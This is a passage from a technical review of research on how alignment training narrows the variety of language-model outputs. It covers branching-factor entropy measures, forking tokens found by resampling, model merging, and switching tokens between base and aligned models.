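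A story can't combine alternatives in this way. It usually has one main character and one main setting, so when most of a model's stories share them, no single story makes up for the lost variety. The same is true of a single name, slogan or recommendation. Lake and colleagues studied questions that a longer answer can cover more fully, while Springer and colleagues studied stories, so their results are compatible. Tasks with checkable answers show both effects. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that quality control and harmful narrowing both occur, in proportions that depend on the task.

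The accounts predict different results as the number of samples grows. To test them, researchers could draw several hundred answers from each model, split them into separate ideas, have people judge each idea regardless of the quality of the surrounding text, and count the useful ideas in equal amounts of text. If alignment mainly gathers and filters, a few aligned answers should contain nearly all the useful ideas in the base model's whole sample. If it narrows the range, the aligned model should run out of new ideas while the base model continues to produce good ones. For stories, an equivalent test would compare the entropy of settings and plots only among stories above a fixed standard of quality.

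### Recovering diversity without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while a trained model is generating text. If that were true in general, token-level switching could not work. Their evidence comes from making Think models skip their written reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks, the final answers remained about as similar to one another as before.

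Summaries were an exception, although the paper's text says that diversity never recovered. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

| Source of texts | Distance: base | Distance: Think | Distance: no reasoning | Wins: Think | Wins: no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2 | 12.5 |
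| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8 | 49.6 |
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0 | 73.9 |

Quality fell sharply as the distances rose, so much of the added variety probably came from worse summaries. The experiment shows that skipping the reasoning is a poor way to recover diversity. It doesn't rule out other methods, because the aligned model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, stayed the same throughout. Karouzos and colleagues did not try switching, which also uses the base model's weights.

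Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, recovered output diversity by combining layers from the aligned and base versions of a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took the first i layers from the aligned version and the rest from the base version, with no further training. They tried every possible i with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and sampled ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarization, stories and dialogue.

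Almost all the merged models had higher semantic diversity than the aligned model. Sumita and colleagues also measured quality for translation and summarization. With Llama 2, merging gave better trade-offs between quality and semantic diversity than changing the temperature of either original model. With Qwen2.5, merging did better than changing the aligned model's temperature and about as well as changing the base model's.

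The base model's weights can therefore restore some diversity without retraining. The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing, because the researchers didn't measure the quality of the stories or dialogues. They also prompted the aligned models without their chat format, which probably explains why the aligned Qwen2.5 scored below its base model on quality. Because merging mixes the two models at every token, it can't show which tokens must come from the base model to restore diversity.

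Switching back to the base model may not restore diversity if the base model's own answers converge. Fortier and colleagues asked three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain prompt, the metaphors were varied, and Llama 3.1 compared time to things like a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. The effect was weaker for hope and nostalgia, where the most common image made up 16% to 34% of the metaphors.

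They argue that alignment mostly brings out preferences that a model acquired in pretraining. When they fine-tuned the Llama base model on general examples that included metaphors about other subjects, it settled on favorite images for most of the five topics, though none of those images were in the fine-tuning data. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the river remained the favorite, but five to seven copies of the example taught the model the new image. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a preference as well as reveal one, which fits the story experiment in which models learned to write about fewer topics.

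The metaphor experiment is a problem for schemes that give the aligned model only the opening. "Sure! Happy to help." has nothing to do with time, yet it greatly narrowed what a base model wrote next. An aligned model could reduce the variety of ideas without writing any content tokens. The effect may not extend to longer texts, since the movie reviews in the Switch Generation experiments stayed varied even though the aligned model opened every one. A review or story gives the base model many later points to diverge, whereas a metaphor ends within a few words of its opening.

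## Entropy measurements of where in an answer the choices narrow

If an opening like "Sure! Happy to help." can make a base model produce repetitive output, an answer may lose much of its variety before it reaches its subject. Measuring entropy at successive token positions can show where the choices narrow. Researchers usually report the result as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens.

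### The branching factor

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, an earlier version of *LLM Probability Concentration*, treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that forks at every token. If every fork had B equally likely branches, a tree N tokens deep would hold B^N answers. Real forks vary, so they take the effective number of answers from the entropy of the whole answer and then find the B that would produce it:

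B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

In a two-token answer, one model might choose between two equally likely tokens at each step, while another chooses among four equally likely tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both can write four answers, so both have an average branching factor of 2. Because the average doesn't show where the choices are, Yang and Holtzman also calculate the branching factor for successive stretches of five tokens.

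A small difference in the branching factor can mean a large difference in the number of effective answers. In the earlier hypothetical answer of 100 tokens, the base model had about 600 effective answers and the aligned model had between three and four, yet their branching factors are 1.07 and 1.01.

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so Yang and Holtzman estimate the entropy from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, they calculate the exact entropy at each step. For longer ones, they use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model drew:

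B ≈ exp( (1/M) × Σ [ −(1/Tᵢ) × log P(yᵢ | x) ] )

Here M is the number of samples and Tᵢ is the length of sample i. If the tokens in a four-token sample have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.8, the product is 0.1 and the estimate from that sample alone is 0.1^(−1/4), or about 1.8.

The shortcut works because the average value of −log p over a model's own draws is the entropy. A single token's −log p may be higher or lower than the entropy, but these deviations are uncorrelated across steps, so they mostly cancel over a long answer. The variance of their average over N tokens shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Yang and Holtzman recommend the exact calculation for answers shorter than about 20 to 50 tokens.

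They also warn that small samples miss rare, high-entropy continuations. In one test, the estimate kept rising as they went from 4 samples to 64. They therefore treat their values as lower bounds and put more trust in the ratio between a base model and its aligned version. The ratio also helps because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces changes the branching factor even if the range of answers stays the same, and two models from one family usually share a tokenizer.

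### How far alignment lowers it

Yang and Holtzman measured Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on exam questions, news articles, stories, a task with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. They later added OLMo-2, Qwen3, summarization and multilingual prompts. The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times as high as the aligned models'. At the start of an answer, the branching factor was about 12 in base models and about 1.2 in strongly aligned ones.

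The first version of the paper gave the tenfold gap as an average over whole answers. The revised text, which also appears in Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, gives an overall gap of two to five times. Later work has repeated the first version's claim; *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes an order-of-magnitude reduction without limiting it to the opening of the answer.

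Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Yang and Holtzman changed each of the four one at a time and averaged the resulting changes in the branching factor. Alignment accounted for roughly 80% or more of the combined effect on every task.

The gap nearly vanished in one setting. The table shows results on science and mathematics questions from MMLU at a temperature of 0.6. The first-token figures come from the project's web page, *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor (BF)*. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy when the model answers each question once. The two distilled models are reasoning models.

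| Model | Branching factor, first token | Branching factor, whole answer | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 2.41 | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.44 | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.77 | 1.23 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 2.53 | 1.35 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.73 | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.77 | 1.23 | 27.1 |

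At the first token, the ordinary aligned models had slightly more options than their base models. The low temperature narrows every model's choices, which hides some of the difference. The researchers also test this benchmark with five worked examples in the prompt, which show a base model what form its answer should take. A suitable prompt alone may therefore bring a base model's branching factor most of the way to an aligned model's.

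Even so, over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 gives an effective number of answers about ten times that of 1.28. Within each model size, a lower branching factor went with less variation in accuracy, though the table has only three models of each size.

Raising the temperature also has less effect when the branching factor is low. When Yang and Holtzman raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed the top-p limit, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on these questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its aligned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Alignment isn't the only influence, since the accuracy of the smaller aligned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a slightly larger proportional drop than the 70B base model's.

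The branching factor is an average per token, so using it to compare whole answers ignores their length. A 50-token answer with a branching factor of 3 has about 55 nats of entropy. A 500-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 91, so the model with the lower branching factor has more possible answers. Lake and colleagues found that aligned models often write much longer answers. Comparing the two models at the same position avoids this problem, and the gap between them at the start of an answer is large.

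### Narrowing as an answer grows

The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random characters with no topic. Yang and Holtzman call this self-narrowing, meaning that fewer continuations remain plausible as a model has more of its own text to continue. The branching factor can still rise at individual positions.

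One experiment separates self-narrowing from the effect of alignment by replacing the start of an answer with random tokens. The model ordinarily writes the first 30 or 60 tokens itself, but in the altered run it continues from the same number of randomly drawn tokens. The model and the position are the same in both runs, so any difference in the branching factor must come from the preceding text.

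In three pairs of base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. It was lower throughout in the aligned models and fell faster. Yang and Holtzman conclude that the branching factor falls with or without alignment, and that alignment determines how low it is and how quickly it falls. One aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a less regular curve, but its branching factor only ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4, so noise could easily change the shape.

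However, the experiment changes two things at once, because random tokens are both meaningless and not written by the model. A coherent passage by a person or another model would better test whether a model's choices narrow because the text is its own or because any sensible passage makes the next words easier to predict. This distinction matters for token-level switching because each model often continues text the other wrote.

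Other kinds of unexpected text also widen the choices. Yang and Holtzman gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had happened next. In one case, a robot was carrying a fragile package to a packing station. The branching factor was higher when the message reported a cart blocking the corridor than when it reported normal progress. Replacing the message with random characters also raised it. The effect was smaller in heavily aligned models, and sometimes close to zero. In the task with banned words, adding prohibitions could also raise the branching factor.

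A handoff can introduce this kind of surprise. If the incoming model's word fits badly, the other model may become less certain about how to continue. Gan and colleagues gave this explanation for the repeated handoffs in Nudging. Some of the entropy after a handoff may therefore come from the poor fit and not necessarily lead to new ideas.

The later part of an answer can contain more total entropy than the start, even with a low branching factor, because it has more tokens. Ten opening tokens with a branching factor of 12 contribute about 25 nats, while two hundred later tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 contribute about 36. But an early choice can settle the subject, while a late one may only affect the wording of a sentence.

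*Beyond Surface Alignment* uses this difference in a sampling method that starts with a high temperature, which helps the model find different approaches to a problem, and lowers it as the answer grows to help the model finish each one coherently. The thesis developed the method for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so it does not test variety in open-ended answers.

### The training stages that narrow it

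Yang and Holtzman used checkpoints released from successive stages of OLMo-2's training to see which stage lowered the branching factor most on stories. The models went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Model | Drop from supervised fine-tuning | Drop from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
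| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The order reverses between the two sizes, so neither stage is always the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the losses occurred at different stages in two lines of Olmo 3, though they measured embedding distance instead of token entropy.

A second set of checkpoints, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, covers more training methods. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it to 2.17. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own answers with a reward model, had almost the same effect as DPO, with a branching factor of 2.17 in the paper and 2.19 in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 87% of the drop in entropy from the base model to the DPO model.

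*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* uses a different measure and reports a compatible pattern, in which supervised fine-tuning selects part of the base model's distribution and later preference training stays within that part. If this pattern holds generally, starting from the fine-tuned model instead of the fully aligned one would recover only a little of the lost breadth. The OLMo-2 13B result gives reason to doubt that the pattern is general.

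Repeated rounds of preference training don't always narrow a model further. In the second set of checkpoints, iterative DPO, which uses new preferences collected on the model's latest answers, preserved some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed. Yang and Holtzman suggest that fresh answers expose the model to more possible solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also trains on fresh answers and narrowed the model about as much as ordinary DPO.

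*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) likewise found that the branching factor rose during repeated DPO in every run where training amplified the behavioral trait under study. It then dropped sharply after the second or third round. The estimates used five samples per prompt, so the changes are more informative than the absolute values.

### A few aligned words in a base model's answer

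Yang and Holtzman propose that a base model already contains the narrow paths an aligned model follows, and that alignment mostly teaches the model to write a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", that lead onto those paths. If so, the problem the metaphor experiment raised for switching would be general.

One test used Nudging, with the base model Llama-3-70B writing most of each answer and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying single words where the base model's top-1 probability was low. Because the aligned model was the smaller of the two, any change in the answers was less likely to come from its being more capable.

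The branching factor fell faster than when the base model wrote alone, and the drop was quicker on open-ended instructions than on MMLU. Most handoffs came early. Yang and Holtzman conclude that a few stylistic tokens are enough to lower a base model's branching factor to the level typical of aligned models.

Some of this drop may be built into the procedure, because Nudging replaces the very positions where the base model has the most entropy. Consider a base-model answer with 10 uncertain tokens at 2 nats each and 90 others at 0.3. Its total entropy is 47 nats, and its branching factor is 1.60. Now suppose an aligned model supplies the 10 uncertain tokens but has no effect on the other 90. The result depends on how one counts the inserted tokens:

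| Treatment of the 10 inserted tokens | Branching factor |
|---|---|
| Score them with the aligned model, at 0.2 nats each | 1.34 |
| Leave them out | 1.35 |
| Score them with the base model, at 2.5 nats each | 1.68 |

Under either of the first two methods, the branching factor falls sharply even though the aligned words haven't steered the base model at all. Under the third, it rises, because the base model assigned low probability to the inserted words. A drop under the third method would therefore be strong evidence of steering.

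Yang and Holtzman state only that they computed the branching factor as in their earlier experiments. One model wrote each answer in those experiments, so it's unclear which model's probabilities they used for the inserted words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* repeats the experiment with the same description and adds no analysis that would distinguish the two explanations.

The timing of the handoffs also doesn't show whether the early words narrowed the base model's remaining choices. If they did, it would need less help later. But a base model's own words also make it more certain as its answer grows, so uncertain positions should cluster near the start even when it writes alone.

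A fairer comparison would record the base model's full entropy at every position before the router acts, including positions the router then hands to the aligned model. In the example above, this gives 1.60 with or without nudging, which correctly indicates no steering. A real steering effect would lower the entropy at positions after an aligned word. A further control would insert the base model's own top token at the uncertain positions. If that lowered later entropy just as much, the drop would be due to committing to a word, regardless of its style.

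Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment gives better evidence for steering, because the base models wrote everything after the friendly opening and no other model replaced their uncertain tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* similarly describes the nudging result as the effect of a short aligned-style prefix, but in nudging the aligned model can supply tokens anywhere in the answer.

The inserted words may also not have been stylistic, since the router chooses between the models based only on uncertainty. If the aligned model named a town to recommend, the later text would narrow because its subject was now fixed. A router that left names and objects to the base model could avoid that loss of diversity, but not a loss caused by a word like "Sure". Classifying the inserted words and measuring the entropy after each kind would show how much each contributes.

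### Token entropy and variety of meaning

Even a correctly measured drop in the branching factor might not be a loss of ideas. Yang and Holtzman give two examples in which the branching factor doesn't match the variety of ideas. If a model chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues in almost the same way, its branching factor at that step is 2 but its answers barely differ. If it gives 99% of the probability to one token and 1% to another that leads to a completely different answer, its branching factor is only about 1.06, even though the rare answer contains a new idea.

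A 50-token answer with a branching factor of 2 has about 35 nats of entropy, and an even choice among twenty towns accounts for only about 3 of those nats. Nudging could therefore remove half of the total entropy and leave all twenty towns equally likely, or remove less than a tenth and always recommend the same town. Some of the base model's entropy also comes from failed answers, and losing those answers would be an improvement.

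The branching factor doesn't reliably track variety of wording either. Yang and Holtzman found that its correlation with distinct-n was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. They leave its relation to diversity of meaning for later work. For nudging, one could study that relation by sampling many complete answers to each prompt, grouping the good ones by meaning and checking whether the number of groups falls with the branching factor.

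## Resampling experiments on tokens that change the meaning of an answer

A high branching factor can come from many ideas or from many ways of wording one idea. Resampling can distinguish the two cases. Researchers replace one token in an answer with another that the model might have written, have the model finish the text many times, and check whether the finished answers now mean something different. If they do, the token is called a forking token.

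### How resampling finds forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed the method and tested it on GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. It has three stages:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding.
2. At each position of that answer, the researchers take up to ten of the likeliest tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. The model completes the answer 30 times from each one.
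3. A second model reads every completion and extracts its final answer.

This gives a distribution of outcomes at each position. The share of a final answer a at position t is

share of a = Σ P(w | prefix) × (share of completions after token w that end in a)

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens w. Suppose an answer has a share of 40% just before a token and 95% just after it. That one token has then settled most of what was still open. A statistical model looks for abrupt changes of this kind along the answer.

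One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the model had to name the actress. It wrote "Mia", and the outcomes collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" changed the outcomes completely.

Some forks were at tokens that look trivial, rather than at obvious places such as names. In a mathematics problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote another token there. The parenthesis only introduced a detail, such as the unit, that the solution didn't need. In another case, the outcome depended on whether the model wrote "that" or "who".

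Bigelow and colleagues analyzed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The third column below gives the share of answers with at least one abrupt change. The last column gives the average chance of sampling a whole answer without picking a token that greatly shifts the outcomes. With two possible answers, a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8 is large enough to count.

| Task | What the model does | Answers with an abrupt change | Chance of no large shift |
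|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracks which way up a coin is | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solves multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answers general knowledge questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Combines several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Writes a short story | 7% | 0.27 |

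The two measures can disagree because an answer may be stable along the path the model took even though many alternatives would have led to different answers. Small risks also add up. If 30 positions each carry a 5% risk of a large shift, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 21%.

We can learn little about creative writing from the low figure for stories, because each story had to end with one of two given endings. A token that changed the hero or the setting but not the ending would not count as a fork. This limitation matters because switching is supposed to help most with open-ended writing.

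Thirty completions are also too few for a precise estimate, since a measured share of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with 200 completions for each candidate token, using two models with 8 billion parameters. Much of the apparent movement from one token to the next was sampling noise. With enough completions, the curves were smooth except at a few sharp forks, and most tokens barely changed the outcome. In 35 of the questions, at least one step moved more than 15 percentage points of probability between final answers, and in 21 at least one moved more than 20.

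### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

Resampling every position takes a lot of compute. The original study used about a million tokens for each question. Measuring entropy takes much less compute, and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for forks in over a million tokens of reasoning that Qwen3-8B produced while working on AIME competition problems.

About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the next token was almost certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "unless", "because", "suppose" and "assume", while those with the lowest included word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Many of the high-entropy tokens would therefore count as stylistic.

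Wang and colleagues then set one temperature for tokens with entropy above the 0.672 cut-off and another for the rest, varying one while keeping the other at 1. Raising the temperature only at high-entropy tokens gave much higher accuracy than raising it only at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Lowering it at high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others.

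The result for higher temperatures is weaker evidence of forking than the result for lower temperatures. A random token in the middle of a word or formula is usually an error, so raising the temperature there would reduce accuracy even if no high-entropy token ever changed an answer. The drop in accuracy at lower temperatures suggests that the model benefits from being able to choose among several tokens at uncertain positions. But the researchers measured accuracy, not how much the answers varied in meaning.

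They also compared a base model, Qwen3-14B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In the trained model's answers, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same for both models, so this kind of training mostly preserves where the model is most uncertain. Preference training might change those positions more.

Other ways of choosing forks produce different tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) chooses branching points based on the model's confidence, and its most common forking tokens on AIME problems were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "−". About 83% of its forks came during or just after a key reasoning step.

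### Synonyms and the rollout test

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, object that high entropy can come from harmless synonyms. A model may split its probability between "company" and "company's" and then reach the same conclusion either way. They therefore use entropy only to pick candidates, and then test each one:

1. Choose the k positions with the highest entropy.
2. Replace the token at each position with each of its m likeliest alternatives.
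3. Generate n continuations (rollouts) from each replacement.
4. Calculate the share of continuations whose final answer differs from the original. If the largest share exceeds a cut-off α, the position is a fork.

They applied the test to models that judge whether two numbers in company documents refer to the same fact. In a model trained first on worked explanations and then by reinforcement learning, the frequent forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". In models trained in other ways, the frequent forks were mostly words like "but", "if", "because" and "possible".

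"But" and "because" remained on the list after a test designed to remove tokens that make no difference, so the synonym objection doesn't show that discourse words are harmless.

However, the test can wrongly count a token as a fork, because it compares each continuation with the single original answer and not with other continuations from the original token. Suppose a model would answer "same" 60% of the time and "different" 40%, whichever of two synonyms it used. If the original answer was "same", about 40% of the continuations after the other synonym would differ from it, so a 30% cut-off would count that synonym as a fork. Sampling continuations from the original token as well, and comparing the two distributions, would avoid this error.

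The test also misses forks where the model is nearly certain of one token, because those positions have too little entropy to become candidates.

### Relating a token's entropy to variety of meaning

Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, give a formal condition under which the entropy of a token does measure variety of meaning. They study diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. The definition doesn't depend on that order. For a token Y and the meaning M of the finished text, Y is a fork if

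H(Y | M) ≤ ε and H(M | Y) ≤ δ

for small ε and δ. In words, anyone who knows the meaning can nearly always tell which token the model wrote, and anyone who knows the token can nearly always tell the meaning. The joint entropy of Y and M equals both H(Y) + H(M | Y) and H(M) + H(Y | M), so it follows that

H(Y) − ε ≤ H(M) ≤ H(Y) + δ

Suppose a story begins "Billy woke up in a", and the next word is equally likely to be "hotel" or "spaceship". If each word always leads to its own kind of story, ε and δ are both 0, and the token and the meaning both have an entropy of 0.69. If the two words are synonyms instead, the token's entropy is still 0.69, but knowing the meaning doesn't help to guess the word. Then ε is at least 0.69, and the lower limit on variety of meaning falls to zero.

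To test whether the choice of token at uncertain positions changes the meaning of an answer, Olausson and colleagues took the top 1% of positions by entropy, tried the five most likely tokens at each one, and had the model complete the text each time. At least two valid outcomes with different meanings resulted from 79% of these positions on MATH, but only 44% on GSM8K. For the other 21% on MATH and 56% on GSM8K, the test did not detect a difference in meaning.

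Their experiments also show that the surrounding text can leave only one option for a token that could otherwise have changed the meaning of the answer. Diffusion models often fill in the tokens they are most confident about first. Using this order, the model solved 41.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 26.8% when writing from left to right. Within 64 attempts, however, it solved only 70.7%, compared with 76.8%. By the time the model reached an uncertain position, the tokens around it had often determined which token had to go there. For example, if a function body already uses one software library, the model has to import that library.

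### A criterion for semantic forks

Real tokens are rarely perfect forks or perfectly harmless, so a graded measure is more useful. A token is a semantic fork to the extent that knowing it reduces uncertainty about the meaning of the finished answer. In information theory, this reduction is the mutual information between the token and the meaning:

I(Yₜ ; M | prefix) = H(M | prefix) − H(M | prefix, Yₜ)

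*IAPO* (2026) uses the same quantity, with the final answer in place of M, to score tokens when training reasoning models. By the chain rule, the token scores, averaged over the prefixes a model would write, add up to the information that the whole answer gives about its meaning. If the finished text determines its meaning, that total is H(M | x), the semantic diversity of the answers to the prompt. Mutual information therefore measures how much of that diversity enters at each token.

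A token's mutual information can't exceed its entropy, so a choice has to be uncertain to add variety, but not every uncertain choice does. The table applies the criterion to five invented choices, each between two equally likely tokens, so the token entropy is always 0.69.

| Choice | What follows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "Certainly" | The same range of answers | 0 |
| "So" or "However" | "So" leads to "yes" 90% of the time, "However" 10% | 0.37 |
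| "company" or "firm" | The same range of answers | 0 |
| Two character names, with genre as the meaning | One leads to fantasy 80% of the time, the other 20% | 0.19 |
| The same names, with the character's identity as part of the meaning | Each name makes a different story | 0.69 |

The discourse word matters because it determines whether the next sentence supports or challenges the previous one. The synonyms have just as much entropy but don't change the meaning. The value for the names depends on what counts as a change in meaning. Under NoveltyBench's rule, a name matters only if it changes something else, such as the genre, but for someone who wants help naming a character, a different name is a different answer.

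### Stylistic tokens can change the meaning

A stylistic token can still change the meaning of the text that follows it. In the table, the choice between "Sure" and "Certainly" is harmless, but the choice between "So" and "However" changes the meaning. The table also includes both harmless and meaning-changing choices between content words. Similarly, R2R labels tokens by whether they are neutral or change the path of the reasoning, and both groups include stylistic tokens and content words.

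The evidence for forks at stylistic tokens includes the parenthesis that changed the result of a calculation and the "but" and "because" that changed a judgment about two numbers. These are only examples, and no one has counted what share of forks are stylistic. Punctuation may usually have little effect. *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (2026) fixed single tokens in a diffusion model that handles both images and text. Fixing "Starbucks" greatly reduced uncertainty about the surrounding words, while fixing a punctuation mark hardly reduced it. The experiment measured only nearby words, so it could have missed an effect on how the text ended.

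Small grammatical words can also determine much of a story. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an aligned model, write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening marked the nurse as male, for instance with "his", more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Marking the nurse as female changed little, because the model usually wrote the nurse as a woman anyway. A router that treats pronouns only as grammar could therefore let the aligned model determine who the story is about.

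Switching raises a further difficulty, because mutual information averages over the tokens a model would choose for itself:

I(Yₜ ; M | prefix) = Σ P(w | prefix) × D(w)

Here D(w) is the KL divergence between the distribution of meanings after token w and the distribution before it. A token that the base model rarely generates adds little to this average, even if it would change the answer a lot, but a handoff can insert that token every time.

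Suppose a base model recommends one of twenty towns with equal probability, except that 1% of its answers open with "Sure" and always recommend Duluth. The mutual information between the opening token and the recommended town is only about 0.03, so the opening token has little effect on average when the base model chooses it. If a router has the aligned model write "Sure" at the start of every answer, the entropy of the recommendations falls from about 3 to 0. The friendly opening in Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment had a similar but milder effect. Judging a handoff therefore requires comparing the meanings that follow the inserted token with those that would have followed the base model's own choice.

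### Switching late in an answer

If the early tokens settle most of an answer's meaning, switching to a base model late can add few new ideas. Yang and colleagues took answers to MMLU questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and sampled new continuations from the same model. Accuracy dropped sharply in both cases. They conclude that the model was already committed to a path, and that anyone who wants several different answers should branch early.

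The drop is hard to explain on those grounds, however. The new continuation came from the same model and the same prefix as the old one. If the sampling settings were also the same, the average accuracy should not change, because

P(correct) = Σ P(prefix) × P(correct | prefix)

both for the original answers and for the resampled ones. If the original model is right 60% of the time, cutting its answers at the 200th token and finishing them again should also give about 60%. Something else must have differed between the two runs, such as the temperature, the prompt format or the choice of original answers, and the paper doesn't explain what. The result is therefore weak evidence that late branching does damage. *Fork-Think with Confidence* even found that branching too early often lowered accuracy.

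Other experiments give better evidence that models settle on an answer well before they finish generating text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that the distribution over a model's possible final answers usually stabilizes before any answer appears in the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that reasoned before choosing one of four moves. The chance that the preferred move changed by the next checkpoint fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. At the median, about half of the reasoning came after the agent had committed to its move.

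A late switch will therefore usually change the wording more than the idea. The exceptions are answers that leave part of their content open until late. In one physics question, the result remained open until GPT-3.5 wrote it, with a probability of 54% for a number beginning with 9 and 29% for one beginning with 8. A story can likewise leave its ending open until the last paragraph. All these experiments used a single model, and switching to a second model with different token probabilities might change the idea at a point where the first model no longer would.

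### A direct test on a base and an aligned model

No published study appears to have resampled handoffs between a base model and its aligned version and measured how the meanings of the answers changed. The closest evidence is in *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), which compares models on open-ended prompts before and after alignment training. The aligned models had largely settled on a topic before writing their first token, while the base models had not. When the researchers started an aligned model's answer on a different topic, the model's entropy rose.

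This partly favors switching, because a handoff passes on only the text. A base model that continues after "Sure" doesn't inherit the topic the aligned model had settled on, though the word can still steer it, as it did with the metaphors. When an aligned model takes over after the base model has started on an unusual topic, the aligned model's predictions will probably be less certain than when it writes alone. G. and Lindsey found that each of five aligned models had higher entropy when continuing another model's text than when continuing its own.

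A direct test would start from open-ended prompts and answers written by a base model. At each position where a router would switch to the aligned model, researchers would make three versions of the text. The first would add the aligned model's token, the second a token sampled from the base model, and the third the base model's most likely token, as a control for the effect of committing to any word. The base model would then finish each version a few hundred times to show the effect of the inserted token alone. A second set of continuations, written by both models with the router running as usual, would show the effect of the whole scheme.

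To compare the stories' meanings, the researchers could use Springer and colleagues' story labels and leave out poor stories. They would also have to classify each inserted token as stylistic or content before looking at the results. If stylistic tokens are harmless, the stories that follow the aligned model's "Sure" or "However" should be as varied as those that follow the base model's sampled token, and any loss of variety should come from inserted names, objects and places.

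With 50 prompts, 20 handoffs per prompt and 200 completions of each version, the first set alone would need 600,000 completions. This is computationally feasible, since Switch Generation used 960,000 continuations to create the training data for one task.

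## Trials of diversity and quality under token-level switching

Comparing complete answers can show whether switching restores diversity, even without testing each switch. Wang and colleagues, who ran the pilot experiment with Llama-3-8B, made this comparison for their own method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo). Its best rule uses the aligned model for punctuation and formatting. For other tokens, it uses the base model when that model's top-1 probability is below a threshold. Nudging does roughly the reverse, using the aligned model where the base model is uncertain.

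### Tasks and measures

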